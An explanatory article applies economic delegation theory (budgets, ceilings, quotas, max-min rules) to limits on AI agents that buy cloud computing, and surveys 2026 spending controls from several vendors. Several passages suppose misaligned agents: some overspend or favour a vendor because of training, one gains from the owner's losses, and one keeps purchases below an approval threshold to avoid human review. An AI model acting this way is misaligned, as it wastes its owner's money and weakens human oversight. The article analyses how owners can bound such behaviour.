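# Action budgets and spending caps for AI agents as worst-case delegation rules

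## What problem does a limit on an AI agent solve?

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking its own actions, such as calling other programs, placing orders, sending messages or changing files. People who give work to agents commonly set simple numerical limits, such as a maximum spend or a maximum number of actions per hour, often without knowing exactly what the agent will pursue. Economists have studied a similar problem, called delegation, since the 1970s. In delegation, one party has to leave decisions to another who knows more and may want something different, and she can protect herself only with a rule about what the other may do.

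Suppose a firm lets an AI agent rent the cloud computing power its programs run on. Each day the agent buys capacity for jobs such as backing up a database, computing a sales forecast, and keeping a website running through a busy hour. It reads the logs and the code, so it has a good idea of how much computing each job needs, while the firm's owner knows only roughly what jobs tend to cost. If the agent shared her aims, she could let it buy whatever it chose. But its training or instructions may have made it prone to buying spare capacity for every job, perhaps because failures counted against it but waste did not. It may instead buy too little, or favour one vendor's products for reasons unrelated to the jobs.

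In delegation theory, the owner is the principal, who sets the rules, and the purchasing system is the agent, which is better informed and acts within them. The state is what the agent observes and the principal does not, here how much is worth spending on a job. The action is the amount the agent spends. The bias is the gap between the action the agent would choose in a given state and the one the principal would want, so an agent that would spend $700 on a job that warrants $500 has a bias of $200. A program's preference here means which of the permitted actions it picks. A single number can describe a tendency to spend too much or too little, but a preference for one vendor is a second dimension of disagreement, which the simplest version of the theory leaves out.

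Bengt Holmström set out the delegation problem in 1977 and developed it further in 1984. In his version, the principal cannot pay the agent according to results. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) explains that the contract then reduces to a set of decisions to which the principal commits and from which the agent picks its favourite. Legislatures do something similar when they pass a bill that authorises spending up to a maximum. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) reads such a bill as a menu of every spending level up to that maximum. The set is hard to choose because a wide one lets the agent act on its bias as well as on what it knows.

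Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, argues that adding bonuses would not give a principal a guarantee against unknown preferences, because she would also have to know how the agent trades money off against the actions it likes. His example is a school that pays teachers a bonus to grade properly. A righteous teacher would ignore the bonus, and an apathetic one would put it ahead of the students. The owner of the cloud agent would face much the same problem if she attached rewards to its purchases.

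### One decision and a known bias

Suppose a single job is equally likely to be worth any amount between $0 and $1,000. The state θ is the job's value in thousands of dollars, so it is uniform on [0, 1]. The action a is the amount the agent spends, in the same units. The owner's payoff is −(a − θ)², so she would most like the agent to spend θ. The agent's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², so it would most like to spend θ + b. The owner knows b, which is between 0 and 1/2.

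*Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that the best rule is then to permit everything up to a ceiling of 1 − b, where b is the agent's bias. If 1 represents $1,000 and the agent's bias is $200, the owner should let it spend any amount up to $800.

A cap c binds whenever the agent would like to spend more, which happens in every state between c − b and 1. In all those states the agent spends exactly c. With squared errors, the best single action for a group of states is their average, which here is (1 + c − b)/2. Setting c equal to that average gives the best cap, c = 1 − b. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the same condition for a wider class of problems: the best cap is the action the principal would choose if all she knew was that the cap binds.

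The $800 ceiling in the example limits spending only on jobs worth more than $600. The agent overspends on jobs worth $600 to $800 and underspends on those worth $800 to $1,000, and these errors cancel out on average. On jobs worth less than $600, it always overspends by $200. The owner accepts this because the alternative is losing the agent's knowledge of which jobs are small.

A larger bias calls for a lower ceiling. Kartik and colleagues call the general pattern, in which a more closely aligned agent gets more discretion, the Ally Principle. Holmström proved it under fairly general conditions for rules that permit an unbroken range of actions. When the bias reaches 1/2, the ceiling is also 1/2, or $500, and the agent wants to spend at least that much even on a worthless job. It therefore spends $500 whatever it sees, the same result the owner would get by ordering that amount herself.

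Tanner explains why a plain ceiling works better than a rule that also forbids a middle range, such as amounts between $400 and $600. An agent whose target falls in that range picks the nearer edge, so it overshoots by anything from $100 to $300 instead of a steady $200. The average error is the same but the spread is wider, which leaves an owner who minds large errors more than proportionately worse off. A floor would add nothing, because an agent with an upward bias never wants to spend too little.

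All of this assumes that the agent has single-peaked preferences, which means it has one best level of action and does worse the further it moves from that level in either direction. If the ceiling is below that level, the agent stops at the ceiling. But an agent that would run a job either on a dedicated cluster for $1,000 or not at all has two peaks, and a ceiling of $800 may lead it to spend nothing. The owner would then have prevented a $200 overspend on a job worth $800, but the job would never run.

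Whether a simple cap is best also depends on the distribution of jobs. For a constant bias b, Ball and Gao assume that the density of states falls at a proportional rate of at most 1/b, which is 5 per unit of state when the bias is 0.2. If small jobs are so common and large ones so rare that the density falls faster, the best set of permitted actions can have gaps. The agent must also already know the state. Ball and Gao study an agent that has to exert effort to learn it, and the best rule then changes even if the state is uniformly distributed. With a bias of at most 1/4, the principal should raise the cap and prohibit a range of actions around the one the agent would choose without learning the state, which is $700 in the cloud example. Removing that default gives the agent more reason to look into the job.

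### When the owner does not know the bias

So far the owner has known b. Few people who deploy an AI agent could put a number on it. Tanner takes a step in their direction and lets the principal have only probabilities: the bias is one of several upward values, each with a known chance. With quadratic loss a single ceiling is still best, and nothing is gained by offering the agent a choice between different sets of rules. If biases of 0.1 and 0.4 are equally likely, the best ceiling comes out at about 0.71, between the 0.9 and the 0.6 that would suit the two agents separately. (For a principal who minds large errors less than quadratic loss implies, a menu that includes a set with a gap does better.)

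But probabilities over an agent's preferences are hard to obtain, and Frankel does without them. His principal knows the distribution of states and the set of preferences the agent might have. She judges each rule by her lowest expected payoff across the types of agent in that set, and a rule is max-min optimal if no other rule has a higher minimum. Frankel describes this as a game against a devil who sees the rule and then picks the agent. The devil can't change the distribution of states, so the owner in the example guards against a bad purchasing agent but not against an unlucky month.

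The bias b can now be any number, positive or negative, however large. Expanding the agent's payoff gives −(a − θ)² + 2ba, plus terms that its action cannot affect. The first term is the owner's payoff. The second is a preference for more spending regardless of the state, or for less if b is negative, and it outweighs the first as b grows in magnitude. In the limit, the agent takes the highest permitted action in every state, or the lowest, so its knowledge of the job no longer affects what it does.

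The owner's expected losses under four possible rules, in the squared units of the model, come out as follows.

| Permitted spending | Bias of +0.2 | Extreme upward bias | Extreme downward bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1.2 | 0.040 | 0.573 | 0.333 |
| Anything from 0 to 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.173 | 0.333 |
| Anything from 0 to 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

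The ceiling of 0.8 is the best of the four rules if the bias is 0.2. Against an agent that always spends as little as it can, it produces four times the loss of a fixed order to spend $500. If a rule allows more than one action, the highest or lowest allowed action must differ from 1/2, and some extreme type of agent will always choose it. The max-min optimal rule for a single decision is therefore to fix the action at 1/2 and leave the agent no discretion. Frankel's examples give the same answer when there is only one decision.

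A finite bias is enough for this to happen. If the owner is sure that the bias is no larger than some B below 1/2 in either direction, the same calculation gives a floor at B and a ceiling at 1 − B, which meet at 1/2 when B reaches 1/2. On jobs worth at most $1,000, an owner who cannot rule out errors of $500 either way should therefore stop delegating under this criterion. If she is certain that the agent never wants to underspend, she can instead allow any spending up to 1/2. This ceiling has the same worst case as the fixed order and does better against mild upward biases.

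The max-min criterion may well be too pessimistic. Suppose the owner thinks the bias is probably 0.2 but allows some chance that the agent is of the extreme thrifty kind. The $800 ceiling beats the fixed order on average as long as that chance is below about 18 per cent, but the criterion does not depend on that chance at all. The case for the criterion is strongest when the owner has no defensible way to estimate the chance. Frankel makes the related point that a prior over preferences is hard to express when preferences can differ in many ways at once.

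A principal who plans for the worst case therefore gains nothing from her agent's knowledge when there is only one decision. With many decisions, a rule can fix something about the whole series and leave the rest open. An owner with a hundred jobs can set the total in advance and let the agent divide it among them. Frankel proves that requiring the agent to hit that total exactly is max-min optimal when the agent's biases are unknown, unbounded and of the constant kind used here.

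### Four limits and two things to ask of them

The ceiling in the one-job example is a per-action limit, which caps the size of any single action, such as $800 for one purchase. A rate limit caps the number of actions, or the amount spent, within a period of time, and resets each period. A spending cap limits the total money the agent may spend on a task or over a billing period. A cumulative action budget limits the total number of actions, or of something else countable such as calls to outside programs, over a whole task, and does not reset as time passes. The metered quantity is whatever a limit counts, whether dollars, calls, actions or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes).

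The owner of the cloud agent may want two different things from limits like these. One is for the agent to use its knowledge well, so that the money goes to the jobs worth funding. Delegation theory is mostly about this goal. A convenient measure is the surplus share, which runs from 0% for a fixed action chosen without knowing the state to 100% for a principal who sees every state herself. The $800 ceiling achieves about 65% when the bias is known to be $200.

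Someone who delegates purchasing to an AI agent may want a loss bound, an upper limit on total harm that holds whatever the agent's goals are. A cap of $5,000 a month provides this bound if the meter counts every purchase and the purchases can do no harm beyond the money spent. The bound holds even if the agent is careless or buys at random, but it does not ensure that any of the money goes to the right jobs.

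Showing that an agent will use its knowledge well requires an assumption about its preferences, for instance that it differs from the owner only in how much it likes to spend overall. An agent that gained from the firm's losses would violate that assumption and could spend a fixed budget on the jobs that need it least. The bound on the owner's losses would still hold against that agent, because the bound depends on the meter and on how the metered quantity relates to harm. Halving the monthly cap halves the most the owner can lose on purchases, but in a month with many heavy jobs, some would not get computing that was worth buying.

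## Why can a budget make agents with different biases act alike?

Suppose the cloud agent has two jobs, one worth $300 and one worth $700, and the owner has told it to spend exactly $1,000 in total. An agent with an upward bias of $200 would like to spend $500 and $900, which is $400 over the budget. Because its losses grow with the square of each miss, it does best to take $200 off each job, so it spends $300 and $700. An agent with a downward bias of $200 would like to spend $100 and $500, which is $400 under the budget. It adds $200 to each job and also spends $300 and $700. If the jobs are worth $300 and $900 instead, both agents spend $200 and $800. The owner would do the same if she could see what the jobs were worth and had only $1,000 to spend.

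A fixed-sum budget requires the actions over many decisions to add up to exactly a set total. The two agents disagree about how much the firm should spend on computing, but the budget fixes that amount. They agree about how much more one job deserves than another. Frankel (2014, *American Economic Review*) calls a rule aligned delegation if every type of agent the principal considers possible acts under it as if it shared her preferences. With one job, the only such rule is a fixed order, which makes no use of what the agent knows, but a budget over as few as two jobs makes some use of it.

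### What the model assumes

In Frankel's model, the principal delegates N decisions and knows N in advance. The agent observes the state in each decision, and each side's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the separate decisions. Spending on one job therefore doesn't change the value of another, as it would if the sales forecast could run only after the backup had finished. The agent also has the same preferences in every decision. In the constant-bias case, an agent that wants to overspend by $200 on backups also wants to overspend by $200 on forecasts. If its bias were $400 on forecasts and zero on backups, it would use a shared budget to move money from backups to forecasts.

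As in the one-job case, the owner knows the distribution of the states but knows only a set of preferences the agent might have. The jobs may differ, or tend to be large on the same days, as long as she knows this. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) covers the reverse case, in which the principal knows the agent's preferences but not the distribution of states. Under that paper's conditions, delegating each decision separately is robustly optimal, so the principal gains nothing by linking them. The case for a shared budget therefore depends on whether the owner is unsure of the agent's preferences or of the distribution of states.

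The model also restricts the rules she can write. She cannot make payments that depend on what the agent does. She learns about the states only through the agent, so she cannot, for example, check whether the website stayed up and tighten the limits if it did not. Owners of AI agents can often check such things, so a rule that uses logs and outcomes may do better than any rule Frankel considers. Within these restrictions, he compares the budget with every possible rule, including menus, caps on single jobs, lotteries over amounts, and rules that begin by asking the agent what it prefers.

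### The algebra of a constant bias

For a single job, the agent's payoff came to the owner's payoff plus 2ba, where b is the bias and a the amount spent, along with terms the agent cannot affect. (Frankel writes λ for b.) Over all N jobs, then, the agent maximises

(the owner's total payoff) + 2b × (total spending)

Once the rule fixes total spending, the second part is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can raise its own payoff only by raising the owner's. The size and sign of b therefore no longer affect its choices. The same holds if jobs arrive one at a time, because the agent then maximises the expected value of the same expression.

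A budget removes the bias term only if it fixes the right total. Suppose both sides count a mistake on the website three times as heavily as a mistake on the backup. The bias term then contains three times the website spending plus the backup spending, so fixing the plain dollar total does not remove it. Frankel shows that the owner should fix this weighted sum instead, so that each dollar spent on the website uses up three dollars of budget.

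### Why no other rule has a better worst case

Making agents with different biases act alike is only a weak reason to use a budget, since ordering them to spend exactly $500 on each job would do the same. But Frankel proves in four steps that the best fixed-sum budget is also max-min optimal when the bias could be arbitrarily large.

1. Take any rule the owner might write, and consider agents with larger and larger upward biases. The term 2b × (total spending) grows with b while the owner's payoff does not, so these agents care more and more about the total alone.
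2. The rule responds only to the agent's own messages and choices. The highest total the agent can reach is therefore the same whatever the jobs are worth. In the limit the agent reaches that total, K, in every state, and uses its knowledge only to choose among different ways of spending K.
3. Replace the rule with a fixed-sum budget of K. The agent can still divide K in any way it could before, and it now picks the division that the owner would pick. She does at least as well as she did against the extreme agent under the original rule.
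4. The budget gives her this payoff against every type of agent, so its worst case is at least as good as the original rule's. The best budget is at least as good as the budget K.

(If the agent might be extremely thrifty but never extravagant, the same argument runs with the lowest total. Lotteries over amounts do not help, because with squared losses both sides prefer the average amount for certain.)

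Suppose the owner has a hundred jobs, each equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $1,000. Losses are measured in the same squared units as for a single job. Under a ceiling of $800 per job, an extreme spender puts $800 on every job, and the average loss per job is 0.173. If the owner instead fixes the total at $80,000, the agent spends the same amount but puts more of it on the jobs that are worth more, and the loss falls to 0.091. Fixing the total at $50,000, which is what she expects the jobs to be worth altogether, reduces the loss to 0.0008.

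If the owner allowed some slack and accepted any total between $45,000 and $55,000, an extreme spender would always spend $55,000, and the loss would be four times as large as under the exact budget. An unbiased agent would do better with the slack, since in most batches of a hundred jobs it could match every job exactly. The max-min criterion gives no weight to that gain, which is a real drawback. Frankel notes that the result requires unbounded biases. An owner who could put a firm bound on the bias might do better with some slack.

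The proof also applies only when the agent must spend an exact total. If the agent may leave money unspent, an extremely thrifty type spends nothing. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that a ceiling on the total is still the best rule in some cases with quadratic payoffs, when the principal knows the agent's bias.

Frankel lets the owner ask the agent about its preferences, but his budget doesn't use the answer. Zhou (2025) studies a wider class of problems and finds conditions under which a rule based only on the agent's knowledge is still robustly optimal, even though asking about preferences could in principle help by loosening the agent's incentive constraints.

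### How much of the agent's knowledge the budget uses

Frankel works out the value of the budget for independent states that are uniform on [0, 1]. The best total is N/2, an average of $500 per job. If the agent sees all the jobs before it spends anything, it chooses

aᵢ = 1/2 + θᵢ − (average state)

so it misses on every job by the same amount, the gap between $500 and what the jobs turn out to be worth on average. This gap shrinks as the number of jobs grows. The expected loss per job is 1/(12N), against 1/12 for a fixed order of $500, and the surplus share is (N − 1)/N. That is 50% for two jobs and 99% for a hundred. In dollars, the typical miss with a hundred jobs is about $29, compared with $289 under the fixed order.

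The formula can give strange amounts when N is small. Frankel's example has four decisions, one in the highest state and three in the lowest. In the cloud case, these correspond to one job worth $1,000 and three worth nothing, with $2,000 to spend. Every constant-bias agent would spend $1,250 on the good job and $250 on each worthless one, as would the owner if she had to use up the money. If three jobs are worth $1,000 and one is worthless, the formula gives −$250 for the worthless job. A purchasing agent cannot spend a negative amount, so it spends nothing there and about $667 on each of the others. The agents still act alike, but the surplus share is slightly below (N − 1)/N whenever such limits on single actions constrain them.

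An AI agent often has to handle one job before it sees the next, which makes a budget less valuable. With two jobs and a $1,000 budget, the agent spends $250 plus half the first job's value on that job. If the first job is worth $800, it gets $650, and the second gets the remaining $350 even if it is also worth $800. The surplus share is 25%, half of what it is when the agent sees both jobs before spending. For three jobs, Frankel gives 38.9%.

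A general formula follows from how the agent handles surprises. When a job is worth more than the expected $500, the agent spreads the shortfall evenly over that job and all the later ones. A surprise of size s with n jobs left, counting the current one, makes each of them miss by s/n, at a total cost of s²/n. The last job has to absorb its own surprise in full. Adding up the expected costs gives a surplus share of

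1 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)/N

which is about 71% for ten jobs and 95% for a hundred. Seeing the jobs in advance matters a good deal for a handful of jobs and much less for a long series.

### Agents that exaggerate or flatten differences

A constant bias is a narrow kind of disagreement. Frankel gives the example of a teacher who must keep the class average at 3.0. The fixed average solves the problem if her only bias is toward high or low grades. But a teacher who prefers to give every student a B, or who gives many A's and many D's, can meet the average and still grade badly.

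The same thing happens with jobs worth $300 and $700 and a budget of $1,000. If an agent responds half as strongly to a job's value as the owner would like, it spends $400 and $600. If it responds twice as strongly, it spends $100 and $900. Either way, it spends the right total but divides it wrongly between the jobs.

Frankel models such agents with a linear bias, in which the agent's favourite action is mθ + b. The number m measures how strongly the agent responds to the state, and the owner knows neither m nor b. Multiplying out and adding over the decisions, the part of the agent's payoff that it can influence is

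2m × (sum of aᵢθᵢ) + 2b × (sum of aᵢ) − (sum of aᵢ²)

If the rule fixes both the sum of the actions and the sum of their squares, only the first term is left to maximise. Every agent with a positive m and the owner then want to match high actions with high states as closely as possible. Frankel calls this a two-moment mechanism, which is equivalent to fixing the mean and variance of the actions. He proves it max-min optimal when the set of possible agents includes types with an ever larger b and an m that shrinks towards zero.

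For a hundred jobs with uniformly distributed values, all seen in advance, the owner would require the amounts spent per job to have an average of $500 and a standard deviation of slightly under $290, close to the spread of the jobs' values. The agent still decides how much each job gets within those two constraints. With only two jobs, the constraints determine both amounts, and the agent chooses only which job gets the larger one. The surplus share is then one third, compared with one half for the plain budget.

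### When the owner knows only that better jobs should get more

Suppose the owner is willing to assume only that the agent, like her, has increasing differences. This means that a higher state makes a higher action more attractive. Formally, for any amounts a₁ < a₂ and states θ₁ < θ₂,

U(a₂|θ₂) − U(a₁|θ₂) ≥ U(a₂|θ₁) − U(a₁|θ₁)

so moving from the smaller amount to the larger is worth at least as much to the agent on the better job. The agent may still love spending or hate it, or prefer medium amounts to extreme ones. Its preferences need not even be single-peaked. An agent that wants either a dedicated cluster for $1,000 or no run at all can satisfy the condition, provided the cluster appeals to it more when the job is worth more.

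Frankel proposes a ranking mechanism for such agents. The owner sets N amounts in advance, the agent ranks the jobs from least to most valuable, and the larger amounts go to the jobs ranked more valuable. An agent that ranked a $300 job above a $700 job would give the $300 job the larger amount. By the inequality, swapping the two amounts would leave the agent at least as well off. An honest ranking is therefore optimal for every agent in the class, and it is also what the owner wants. Frankel credits Chakraborty and Harbaugh, who in 2007 studied rankings as a way for an informed party to communicate when the other side cannot commit to a rule.

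The owner sets each amount equal to the expected value of the job that will receive it. With uniform states, the amounts are $333 and $667 for two jobs, and $250, $500 and $750 for three. The surplus share for N jobs is (N − 1)/(N + 1), or 33% for two jobs and 50% for three. The owner loses something by using a ranking because it doesn't show how far apart the jobs' values are. Jobs worth $490 and $510 get the same $333 and $667 as jobs worth $50 and $950, while a budget would let the agent spend $490 and $510 on the first pair.

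A principal would give up that flexibility only if she feared agents that could abuse it. Frankel calls a set of possible preferences rich if it contains certain extreme agents. Suppose a rule fixes total spending but not the spread of the amounts. A rich set includes an agent that cares more about the spread than about any job, and it will push the spread as far as it can, whatever the jobs are worth. If the rule also fixes the spread, another agent cares most about how lopsided the amounts are. The same is true of every other feature of the list of amounts, so whatever the principal leaves open about the list, some type of agent will settle it without regard to the jobs. In the worst case, she therefore loses nothing by fixing the whole list herself and letting the agent decide only which job gets which amount.

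Frankel's main theorem combines richness with a second condition, that every possible agent would assign the amounts on any fixed list as the owner would. If both conditions hold, the best list is max-min optimal. The set of possible agents has to be large enough that some agent would misuse any freedom over the list, but small enough that none would misuse the freedom to assign the amounts on it. In the general version, which allows lotteries, the list gives the expected number of times each action occurs.

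The extreme agents in the proof have payoffs that contain very high powers of the amount spent, and Frankel says he did not choose them for their economic meaning. They matter because broader sets, such as all agents with increasing differences, contain them. An owner who can rule out agents with strong preferences about the shape of a list has a reason to use a budget instead. If the biases are known to be constant, the budget is the better rule even in the worst case.

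### Lists when jobs arrive one at a time

An agent that must act on the first job before it sees the second cannot rank the two. For this case, Frankel replaces ranking with a sequential quota. A quota is a fixed list of actions, each of which the agent must use a set number of times across its decisions. In the sequential version, the agent uses one action from the list on each job as it arrives, until none is left.

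Increasing differences no longer guarantee alignment here. Suppose each job is small, medium or large with equal probability, and the agent must make one minor and one major purchase over two jobs. The first job is medium. The owner sees a medium job as almost small, so she would make the minor purchase now and save the major one for the second job, which might be large. An agent that sees a medium job as almost large would make the major purchase now. Both rank the three kinds of job in the same order, but they disagree about how a medium job compares with an unknown one.

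To rule this out, the two sides must agree on how to compare uncertain jobs. Frankel assumes that each side's payoff is equivalent to −(c(a) − θ)², where c can be any continuous function that never decreases in a. Both sides then judge an uncertain job by its expected value. The agent's favourite amount can still rise slowly or steeply with the job's value, but it must keep rising wherever it lies between the smallest and largest possible amounts. With payoffs of this form, the best sequential quota is max-min optimal against a rich set of agents.

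With two uniform jobs, the list is $375 and $625, and the agent uses the smaller amount first if the first job is worth less than $500. With three jobs, the list is about $305, $500 and $695. On the first job, the agent uses the smallest amount if the job is worth less than $375, the largest if it is worth more than $625, and the middle one otherwise. The amounts are closer together than in a ranking because the agent sometimes has to use a leftover amount on a job it doesn't suit. The surplus share is 18.75% with two jobs and 30.5% with three.

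The table compares the rules when states are independent and uniformly distributed and limits on single actions are too loose to have any effect. The figures for two and three jobs are Frankel's, and those for ten follow from the same formulas.

| Rule | Agent sees the jobs | 2 jobs | 3 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sum budget | All in advance | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| Ranking | All in advance | 33% | 50% | 82% |
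| Fixed-sum budget | One at a time | 25% | 39% | 71% |
| Sequential quota | One at a time | 19% | 31% | 62% |

For each of these numbers of jobs, the owner gains more from letting the agent see all the jobs before deciding than from knowing that its bias is constant. If the owner collects ten purchase requests and lets the agent decide on them together, a ranking yields 82% of the possible surplus, compared with 71% from a budget that the agent spends as requests come in.

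### Agents with costs of their own

Quotas also work for another class, which Frankel calls altruistic preferences with private costs. Such an agent cares about the owner's payoff and also about something that depends only on the actions. The cloud agent might avoid purchases above $600 because they trigger a request for human approval. Under a budget, it could keep every purchase below $600 and underfund the large jobs. A quota that requires thirty purchases above $600 fixes the number of approval requests, so the agent does best by giving those purchases to the jobs that need them most. This holds whether it sees the jobs together or one at a time.

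An agent that cares only about its private costs, and not about the owner's payoff, is at the edge of this class. Under a quota, it is indifferent among all assignments. Frankel's max-min criterion assumes that an indifferent agent picks the option the owner prefers, so the guarantee covers this agent only because of that assumption.

Budgets, two-moment mechanisms and quotas are special cases of a general construction in Frankel's appendix. If the agent's payoff is the owner's plus an unknown, unbounded multiple of some function of the action, the max-min optimal rule fixes the sum of that function over all decisions. For a constant bias, the function is the action itself, so the rule is a budget. If the agent's private cost could be any polynomial of degree J, the rule fixes the sums of the first J powers of the actions. Each further kind of bias that the owner cannot rule out adds another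 total she must fix, which leaves the agent less room to use its information.

### Why the losses shrink as decisions accumulate

The idea that linking many decisions can overcome a conflict of interest is older than Frankel's paper. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved a general version for groups of people with private preferences in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. They mention earlier work by Townsend (1982), in which a person with a risky income shares risk with someone whose income is steady. Limiting how many times the first person can claim a bad year leads to a nearly efficient outcome.

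Jackson and Sonnenschein give the example of two voters choosing between options A and B. Each voter's gain from B over A is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The best decision is the one with the larger total gain. But if the voters were asked how strongly they felt, both would claim to feel strongly. The best rule for a single vote is to choose the option both prefer and toss a coin if they disagree, even when one cares twice as much as the other.

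Now suppose the two voters face many such choices at once, and each must report each of the four values in exactly a quarter of them. A voter who reports a 2 where his true value is 1 has to report a 1 somewhere else, perhaps where his true value is 2. That would shift his influence from a choice he cares about more to one he cares about less. Jackson and Sonnenschein speak of budgeting these reports, but the rule is a quota in the sense used here because it fixes how often each value is reported.

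They prove that as the number of linked problems grows, there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports as truthfully as the quota permits, and the outcomes approach the intended ones. Every other equilibrium also brings people close to the intended payoffs. A voter whose true values don't fall into four equal groups has to misreport some of them, but the law of large numbers makes that share negligible. The target must be efficient, meaning no other way of deciding can make someone better off on average without making anyone worse off. Otherwise people might gain by rearranging their reports. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected the original paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, which was too strict. The theorem holds with a looser bound, and the share of misreports still goes to zero.

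Frankel adapts this argument to a single agent of unknown preferences. Suppose the owner builds a naive list that includes each amount as often as she expects it to be the right one. For a hundred jobs with uniformly distributed values, that means about ten purchases in each $100 band. If there are many jobs and they are independent draws from the distribution she has in mind, their actual values will come close to this pattern, and an agent that shared her aims could give almost every job nearly the right amount. Under aligned delegation, every agent in the class does at least as well for her as that agent would. Her loss per decision therefore goes to zero as N grows, and the same N is large enough for every agent in the class. The best list does no worse than the naive one.

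Jackson and Sonnenschein show that quotas come close to the ideal when there are many decisions, whereas Frankel's max-min result identifies the best rule for any number of decisions, including two. In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) also study finite numbers of decisions. They bound how far a quota's decisions can be from the intended ones and show that no rule without payments can guarantee a smaller gap. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies a receiver who gets her information from a sender with unknown preferences, and likewise finds that she should fix in advance how often she takes each action.

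These limit results concern the loss per decision, and they require each decision to be a small part of the whole. Frankel's condition is that the most important decision's share of the total weight goes to zero. If one of the hundred jobs is a database migration that matters more than the other ninety-nine together, adding more routine jobs does little to protect the migration until their combined weight is far larger than the migration's. Unequal weights also complicate the lists. When one of two jobs counts twice as much as the other, the optimal rule for agents with increasing differences has three amounts. If the agent ranks the important job higher, a coin toss gives that job the middle or the highest amount, and the other job gets the lowest. If the agent ranks the important job lower, a coin toss gives that job the lowest or the middle amount, and the other job gets the highest.

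## Are the caps and rate limits in use the budgets of the theory?

Frankel's budget requires the agent to spend an exact total, and his quotas require it to use every action on a list. The limits that companies offered for AI agents in 2026 set a maximum and let the agent stop anywhere below it. Many also reset every hour, day or month, while Frankel's budget covers the whole series of decisions. A maximum is the better rule if the agent is sure to want too much, but a much worse one if it may want too little.

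### Limits on offer in 2026

Many companies send their agents' calls to language models through a gateway, a service that passes each call to the model's provider and records usage. Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, documentation last updated in September 2026, describes gateway rules that cap spending in dollars over a fixed or rolling window. A fixed window restarts from zero at set times, while a rolling window covers the most recent period of a set length, such as the last 24 hours. The gateway estimates the cost of each call from its tokens and the model's price. Once spending reaches the limit, the gateway refuses further calls until the window resets. An owner can cap all traffic together or set separate caps for each agent, model or provider, and a call goes through only if spending is below the limit in every rule that applies to it.

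Cloudflare also lets an owner send calls to a cheaper model once the main one has used up its allowance. The work then continues, but total spending has no cap unless another rule covers the cheaper model.

Fireblocks, which manages digital currency for companies, recommends giving each agent that pays in such currency its own account, or vault. The agent cannot spend more than the balance, so Fireblocks advises owners to keep it small and refill it on a schedule. Owners can also cap each payment and the total paid per hour or day. Fireblocks applies these caps when the agent asks it to sign a payment, not in the agent's own program, so they hold even if an intruder takes over the computer running the agent.

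AWS's guidance for customers who build agents on its cloud, *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, recommends limits per cycle, per task and per day. A cycle is one pass through the loop in which an agent reasons and then acts. The guidance recommends checking these limits before each call, from outside the agent's loop. It also recommends capping tool calls per session, and slowing an agent as it nears its daily limit so that it does not simply stop.

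Microsoft describes a system called TokenOps that gives each run one budget. A run is a single task from the first model call to the last, including calls by other agents that help with it. Microsoft criticizes gateways for counting by access key when money is spent by run. An owner could approximate a run budget with Cloudflare's rules by labelling every call with a run number and capping the spending for each number, as long as all the calls pass through Cloudflare's gateway.

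Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases from merchants. If the user is present, she approves the final order and payment herself. If she is away, she approves a set of constraints beforehand, and the agent completes the purchase within them. These constraints are recorded in an "open payment mandate", which can include a budget and a list of permitted payment methods. A "closed mandate" then authorises one specific amount, so a budget for several purchases works only if somebody keeps a running total of the amounts authorised.

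Eco, a company that publishes a guide to the protocol, also lists an amount range among the constraints. The lower end of that range is the nearest thing to a floor in any of these systems, but it seems to apply to the size of a payment, and nothing requires the agent to buy at all. An agent that spends nothing also stays within all the other limits.

### A ceiling in place of an exact total

Suppose the cloud agent sees all N jobs before it spends anything and has a constant bias of b per job. The jobs are worth S in total, and the limit is K. Let

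d = (K − S)/N

which is how much the limit exceeds the jobs' worth, per job. If the agent must spend exactly K, it misses the right amount by d on every job, whatever its bias. Under a ceiling of K, it would like to miss by b on every job. It can do so if b is no larger than d. Otherwise the ceiling binds and it misses by d. Its miss on every job is therefore the smaller of b and d.

If the agent is unbiased or biased upward (b is zero or positive), the ceiling is at least as good for the owner as the exact total in every state. When the ceiling binds, the two rules lead to the same spending. When it doesn't bind, the agent misses by b, which lies between zero and d.

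A second argument also applies when single purchases have their own limits. Under a ceiling, the agent can still spend the exact total. If an agent that likes spending stops below the ceiling, it must be getting something in return, and the only other thing in its payoff is the owner's payoff. The owner must therefore be at least as well off as she would have been under the exact total.

The same reasoning does not hold for an agent with a downward bias, which gains from a lower total and so may stop early and leave the owner worse off. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) miss per job for a hundred independent jobs worth between $0 and $1,000, with a limit of $50,000.

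| Agent's bias per job | Exactly $50,000 | At most $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spends as little as it can | $29 | $577 |
| −$200 | $29 | $186 |
| None | $29 | $20 |
| +$20 | $29 | $23 |
| +$200 | $29 | $29 |
| Spends as much as it can | $29 | $29 |

The ceiling gains at most $9 per job in these cases and loses up to $548. Not delegating, which means ordering the agent to spend $500 on every job, would give a typical miss of $289, so the ceiling is far worse than not delegating when the agent is extremely thrifty. But if the owner is sure that the agent never wants to underspend, the ceiling is max-min optimal, because it does at least as well as the best budget against every agent she considers possible, and no rule has a better worst case than that budget.

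An AI agent could well have a downward bias, for example if its instructions tell it to keep costs low or its training penalised every dollar spent. An owner who fears this could add a floor. In the model, a floor set equal to the ceiling recreates the exact total. In practice, a floor on dollars is awkward because an agent can meet it by buying capacity that no job needs.

When jobs arrive one at a time, a ceiling is still at least as good on average as an exact total for every upward-biased agent, but it is worse in some states. Suppose there are two jobs, a limit of $1,000 and a bias of $200, and both jobs turn out to be worth $500. The agent spends $500 on each under an exact total, but about $473 on the first and $527 on the second under a ceiling. It holds money back on the first job because a leftover no longer does any harm, while a shortage on the second job still would.

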